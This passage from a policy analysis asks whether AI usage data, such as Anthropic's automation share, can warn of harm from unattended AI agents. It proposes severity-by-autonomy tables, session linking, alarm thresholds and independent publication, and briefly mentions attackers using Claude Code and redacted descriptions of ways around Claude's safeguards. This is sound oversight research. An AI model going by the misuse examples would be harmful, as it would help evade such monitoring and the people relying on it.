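| Without the first reading | −0.96 |

These results are not enough to conclude that the share rises with agent activity or that it falls as agents spread. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would require about 29 independent readings, which would take about seven years at four a year. More frequent readings would each add less information, because one month's share tends to resemble the next.

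Severe incidents are a further problem because most periods may have none, even when the risk is rising. Suppose agents cause one every two years on average. If the incidents are independent, there is a 61% chance that a given year has none. If the risk doubles to one a year on average, that chance is still 37%. A year without a severe incident would therefore be weak evidence that the risk had stayed low, and a single incident would be weak evidence that it had doubled.

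The average may not reflect the people who cause the worst harm, either. If attackers added 1,000 directive conversations to a sample of a million, an automation share of 45% would rise by about 0.05 points, too little to notice. The real effect would probably be smaller still, because the attackers in the spying campaign used Claude Code, which the chat sample doesn't cover, and Anthropic had removed flagged chats from its August sample.

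A change in the average could still matter for common, less serious harm. If millions of people check AI's work less carefully, wrong payments and deleted files could rise fairly steadily with delegation. These mistakes are the outcome the share has the best chance of predicting, but the public incident databases are unlikely to record most of them.

### Could the warning period be longer?

A defender of the share could reply that 2025 and 2026 are too soon to judge it. People may first learn to delegate in chat, then persuade their employers to buy agents, and only later give those agents access to payments or customer records. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and an early sign of that change might have seemed useless for the first few years.

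The events of 2026 fit this argument if the delay is about a year. The share rose between December 2024 and August 2025, and agent hours at Anthropic surged between March and August 2026. If the delay is seven months, the argument fails, because the fall in the share between August 2025 and February 2026 should have been followed by a slowdown in agent use between March and September 2026. Over most of that period, the hours of Anthropic's interactive agents instead grew at least sixfold relative to employees' hours.

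It's easy to find a delay that fits once the results are known. A one-year delay would be more credible if it also predicted something new. Such a delay implies that growth in agent use should slow between August 2026 and February 2027, a year after the share fell. If growth continues at the same pace, defenders of the share would have to propose a longer delay or accept that the earlier match was a coincidence. The comparable series stops in February 2026, so it can't be used to test a one-year delay on anything that happens after February 2027.

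## How could usage data give a better warning?

Usage data would give a better warning if AI companies counted the consequential actions that AI takes unattended, every month and for every product, instead of inferring them from the style of a conversation. In its February 2026 study of agents, Anthropic recommends that AI companies invest in monitoring after release, because tests before release can't show how people supervise agents in practice.

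Anthropic also advises policymakers against requiring human approval of every action, which it expects to add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It cares more about whether someone can notice a problem and step in. The data should therefore distinguish actions a person approved, actions a person was watching and could have stopped, and actions with neither safeguard.

### Count actions by severity, autonomy and review

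The February study plots groups of tool calls by their average risk and autonomy, and reports human involvement separately. A table that combines all three would show how often the most worrying combination occurs. This one uses invented figures for a million tool calls:

| Likely harm if the action goes wrong | Low autonomy, reviewed first | Low autonomy, not reviewed | High autonomy, reviewed first | High autonomy, not reviewed |
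|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 500,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Serious | 30,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Severe | 700 | 100 | 150 | 50 |

An average would barely reflect changes in the bottom right cell. If minor, serious and severe calls score 1, 5 and 9, the average is 1.204. If the 50 calls in that cell became 500, and minor calls fell by 450, the average would rise only to 1.208.

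Claude already rates all three traits for each call, so Anthropic would need little more than a new calculation to produce the table. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because a cell with 50 calls may involve only two or three customers, and Anthropic hides groups that small. It could combine several months of data, or publish only an upper limit for the cell. The count would also have a margin of error of about 14 calls either way from chance alone, so Anthropic should sample more heavily from calls that a first check marks as severe.

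### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic ran a pilot in 2026 that shows how much of this its existing tools can do. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR studied a similar number from Claude Code. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only totals and cluster descriptions.

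Anthropic paid for the runs. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company could demand changes only to protect privacy, confidential information and its safeguards against misuse, or to correct errors. Its staff redacted or removed clusters covering about 3–4% of conversations in each study, including descriptions of ways around Claude's safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the results but could not.

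The Stanford study *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring risk. It used Claude to rate the stakes of each task and how the user treated the answer. Of the conversations with a task to rate, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes, such as work on contracts or regulatory filings. Anthropic summarized this as over half of conversations involving the delegation of consequential tasks, but 34% of all conversations had no task to rate, so the correct figure is about 37%.

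Users took the answer without changes in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the high-stakes ones. High-stakes conversations with unmodified use therefore made up about 1% of the total (0.66 × 0.12 × 0.13 ≈ 0.010), or roughly 2,600. A warning system needs the same kind of data for agents' actions. These figures cover people using text from a chat, which they may have checked or edited later.

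Users were less likely to rework the answer in high-stakes conversations than in consequential ones (52% compared with 60%) and more likely to ask for explanations (21% compared with 11%). Shao and colleagues describe this pattern as closer scrutiny in one place and as a possible weakening of oversight in another. A separate label for whether anyone checked the result would avoid this ambiguity.

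The pilot's data show how often any two traits occur together, but not how often three do. Suppose half of all actions are highly autonomous, half are consequential and half are unreviewed, and each pair of traits occurs together in a quarter of actions. The proportion with all three could be anywhere from 0 to 25%. Outsiders can't calculate the three-way overlap from the pairs, so Anthropic would have to calculate it.

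The accuracy checks were also weak. Shao and colleagues tested each question on 10 public conversations from WildChat and revised the wording until agreement with human labels rose from 56% to 100%. Because they used the same conversations to revise and to test, the 100% doesn't show how accurate the questions would be on new ones. Even 10 correct answers on new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of 69%. Anthropic found that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data, and it removed one of Oxford's questions.

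In August, Oxford and METR were still writing up their results. Oxford's early findings linked users' feelings to Claude's behaviour, and METR's suggested that newer models save users more time, but neither measured unattended actions.

The partnerships began in February and Anthropic published the results in August. Anthropic called the process slow and resource-intensive, and has not decided whether it can expand the programme. A monthly warning would have to be produced much faster, but reusing the same questions each month should shorten both design and review. To measure how common something is, Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories rather than open-ended clusters, and to include an option such as "nothing notable". Without such an option, Claude will report a problem in every conversation if it is told to name one.

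### Link calls and include agents that run alone

The pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, who probably run many of the agents that work with nobody present. Anthropic also can't reliably link API requests into sessions. It calls for industry-wide research on how to do this while protecting privacy.

Customers could attach a random session number to each request. This would require a small change to their software, but the number would reveal nothing about the content. The record should also show whether a person, a schedule or another agent started the session, and whether each action waited for approval. Recording what started the session matters because, as METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) explains, messages from the model can look as if a person typed them when one Claude Code session starts another. METR found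 no obvious mistakes in 100 messages from its most advanced user.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a consent process that could work here. The platform, which runs AI agents for scientific research, always records totals such as tokens, sessions and the duration of tool calls. It asks users whether it may also record their prompts and tool inputs, with no answer preselected, and records them only if the user opts in.

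Companies that agree to linking may supervise their agents better than those that refuse. If only 30% of API traffic is linked, a low rate of unattended actions in that 30% is weak evidence about the other 70%. Anthropic should therefore publish the proportion of traffic that is linked alongside the results.

Anthropic could start sooner with its own products. It limited its June study of Claude Code to interactive sessions, so it can evidently identify the non-interactive ones. But classifying those would cost more than classifying chats. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, running a classifier on a two-million-token agent run would cost $2. Classifying 100,000 such runs would cost $200,000, while a random sample of 5,000 would cost $10,000.

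### Keep the figures comparable

Whenever Anthropic changes its classifier, it should label at least 10,000 of the new records with the old one too, much as Appel and colleagues did for August 2025. The extra run would cost about $5 at Clio's 2024 rates and require no additional user data. Anthropic would have to keep the old model available after retiring it from its products. Even a frozen classifier's error rates can drift, so the company should plan a replacement and run both classifiers for several months.

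Measuring error rates for each product and language would take much more work, because people would have to read the conversations, with users' permission. Reading 1,000 conversations for every combination of four products and ten languages, at three minutes each, would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. An easier first step would be to test the collaboration labels on synthetic conversations in several languages. Tamkin and colleagues did this for Clio's topic labels, which stayed accurate across languages.

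Tracking a fixed panel of users would help separate changes in behaviour from changes in who uses Claude. If individual automation shares vary as much as they did in Anthropic's June survey, and correlate at 0.7 from one month to the next, a panel of 1,000 people could measure a monthly change to within about 1.1 percentage points. With 10,000 people, the margin would be about 0.3 points. Anthropic would also need to keep sampling all users, because a fixed panel misses newcomers.

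Anthropic's monthly survey can't serve as a panel because it invites a different group each time. Following the same people also makes them easier to identify, and Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy analysis before supporting such research. Researchers could recruit paid volunteers instead. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from people who had agreed to share them for payment. Paying 10,000 people $10 a month would cost $1.2 million a year. This panel could follow people who switch from one company's chatbot to another's agent, but volunteers may use AI differently from everyone else.

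Usage volumes would be the easiest figures to add, since companies already know how many sessions they serve. Companies' main objection is commercial, because usage data can reveal their user base to competitors, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Some figures are already public. Harvard Gazette (2025) reported 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in July 2025, and *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, from the OECD's AI team, estimates visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites from web traffic. Website visits don't include use through coding agents or the API. A company that wanted to keep its totals secret could set the first month to 100 and publish later months relative to it.

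### A sample monthly report

This report from an invented company puts the automation share next to the volumes:

| Product | Sessions | Automation share | Consequential actions | Unattended consequential actions | Unattended actions expected from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 million | 44% | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Coding agent, person present | 10 million | 60% | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 145,000 |
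| Agents with no person present | 1 million | – | 500,000 | 300,000 | 225,000 |
| All products | 111 million | – | 1,700,000 | 460,000 | 380,000 |

The last column is a forecast based on the previous six months. The automation share is blank for agents that run alone because the five labels describe how a person takes part. These agents account for less than 1% of sessions but 65% of unattended consequential actions and nearly all of the unexpected increase. If the automation share in chat had also been 44% the month before, someone following only that figure would have seen no change.

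A real report would also give margins of error, the proportion of API traffic that is linked, and the breakdown by severity and autonomy.

### A sample alarm rule

The company could commit in advance to a rule like this:

1. Raise an alarm if unattended consequential actions are more than 20% above the forecast.
2. Raise an alarm if they exceed 600,000 in a month, whatever the forecast.
3. Within two weeks of an alarm, have people check a sample of the actions and publish what they find.

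In the sample report, the total sets off an alarm because it is 21% above the forecast. The fixed limit is necessary because the forecast adjusts to steady growth. With the forecast alone, unattended actions could increase tenfold over several years without setting off an alarm.

The right threshold depends on how much the figures vary in ordinary months. Suppose they are normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 10%, and that in a dangerous month they average 30% above it with the same spread. Over ten years with six dangerous months, one would expect:

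| Threshold above forecast | False alarms in 114 ordinary months | Dangerous months missed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.1 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 3.0 |

If missing a dangerous month is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the 20% threshold is the best of the three. If it is 50 times as bad, the 10% threshold is best, even though most of its alarms would be false.

Issuing a warning only after two consecutive months above 10% would produce about 2.9 false alarms and miss 0.3 dangerous episodes, if the months vary independently and each dangerous rise lasts at least two months. This is better than issuing one after a single month above 20%, but each warning would come a month later. For agents that can do damage within hours, that delay may outweigh the gain in accuracy.

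The company would need at least a year of data to estimate normal variation. It would also have to compare alarms with later incidents to see whether the alarms warn of real harm.

### Who should publish the figures?

Anthropic has an interest in what its usage figures show. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, said his team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards augmenting workers. He added, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not." He also said he wanted to help Anthropic understand trade-offs between public benefit and its commercial interests.

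Steering towards augmentation could be good for workers, but if the company treated the augmentation share as a target, the share would become a less reliable warning. Suppose Claude started asking a clarifying question before more tasks, and this turned a tenth of directive conversations into task iteration. With a directive share of 32%, the automation share would fall by about 3 percentage points, though nobody would be checking agents' actions more carefully.

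Anthropic also sells agents, so it could profit from figures that show customers trusting Claude with more work. These interests could bias the figures in opposite directions, and neither is evidence that the company has distorted its results. It has published findings that contradicted its expectations, including the lower automation share among long-standing users. But outsiders can't check the underlying conversations.

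Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes an independent alternative called the AI Observatory. Its researchers combined 24,521 conversations with 52 models from several companies, shared by about 5,000 people who had agreed to do so. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports their finding that Anthropic's filter for work-related use would remove 48% of the conversations, and disproportionately the personal and sensitive ones. The collection is useful for testing companies' methods but too small to track rare dangers, since an event that happens in 50 of every million conversations would appear in it about once.

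Surveys can cover users of several companies' products at once, as well as people who have stopped using a product. For *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos questioned 2,021 US adults from a randomly recruited panel. Epoch AI (2026) has since started a monthly tracker with fixed core questions. Surveys could ask whether people check what their agents do, but users can't report actions they never noticed.

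The best arrangement may be for AI companies to run the classifiers while an outside body sets the definitions, alarm thresholds and publication dates. The companies have the data, and the outside body would have less reason to prefer a particular result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) is a partial model because the university lab publishes employment trends in partnership with the research arm of the payroll company ADP. However, a university depends on companies' cooperation and could lose access to the data after publishing an unwelcome result. A regulator that could demand the figures would avoid that problem but would need safeguards against using them to monitor individuals.

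### Why keep the simple share?

The automation share is cheap to produce, since labelling a million conversations would cost about $490 at Clio's 2024 rate. It is also public, and Anthropic (2026) has made it easier to use by adding a connector that lets anyone ask Claude about the index data. Economists already use the labels to compare occupations, and they would lose a useful source if Anthropic replaced the labels with measures designed for safety.

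The share also has past data for comparison, although the record is short and the classifier has changed several times. A count of unattended actions would start with no past data, and companies would probably revise its definitions in the first year.

Anthropic should keep a separate automation share for Claude.ai chats, using the same classifier for as long as possible, and publish it alongside the more relevant figures on unattended actions. A single familiar percentage may draw attention away from those figures, as it would in the sample report, but publishing both takes little extra work, and dropping the percentage would not make people better informed about agents. Once both series cover the same months, analysts could test whether delegation in chat rises before unattended actions do.
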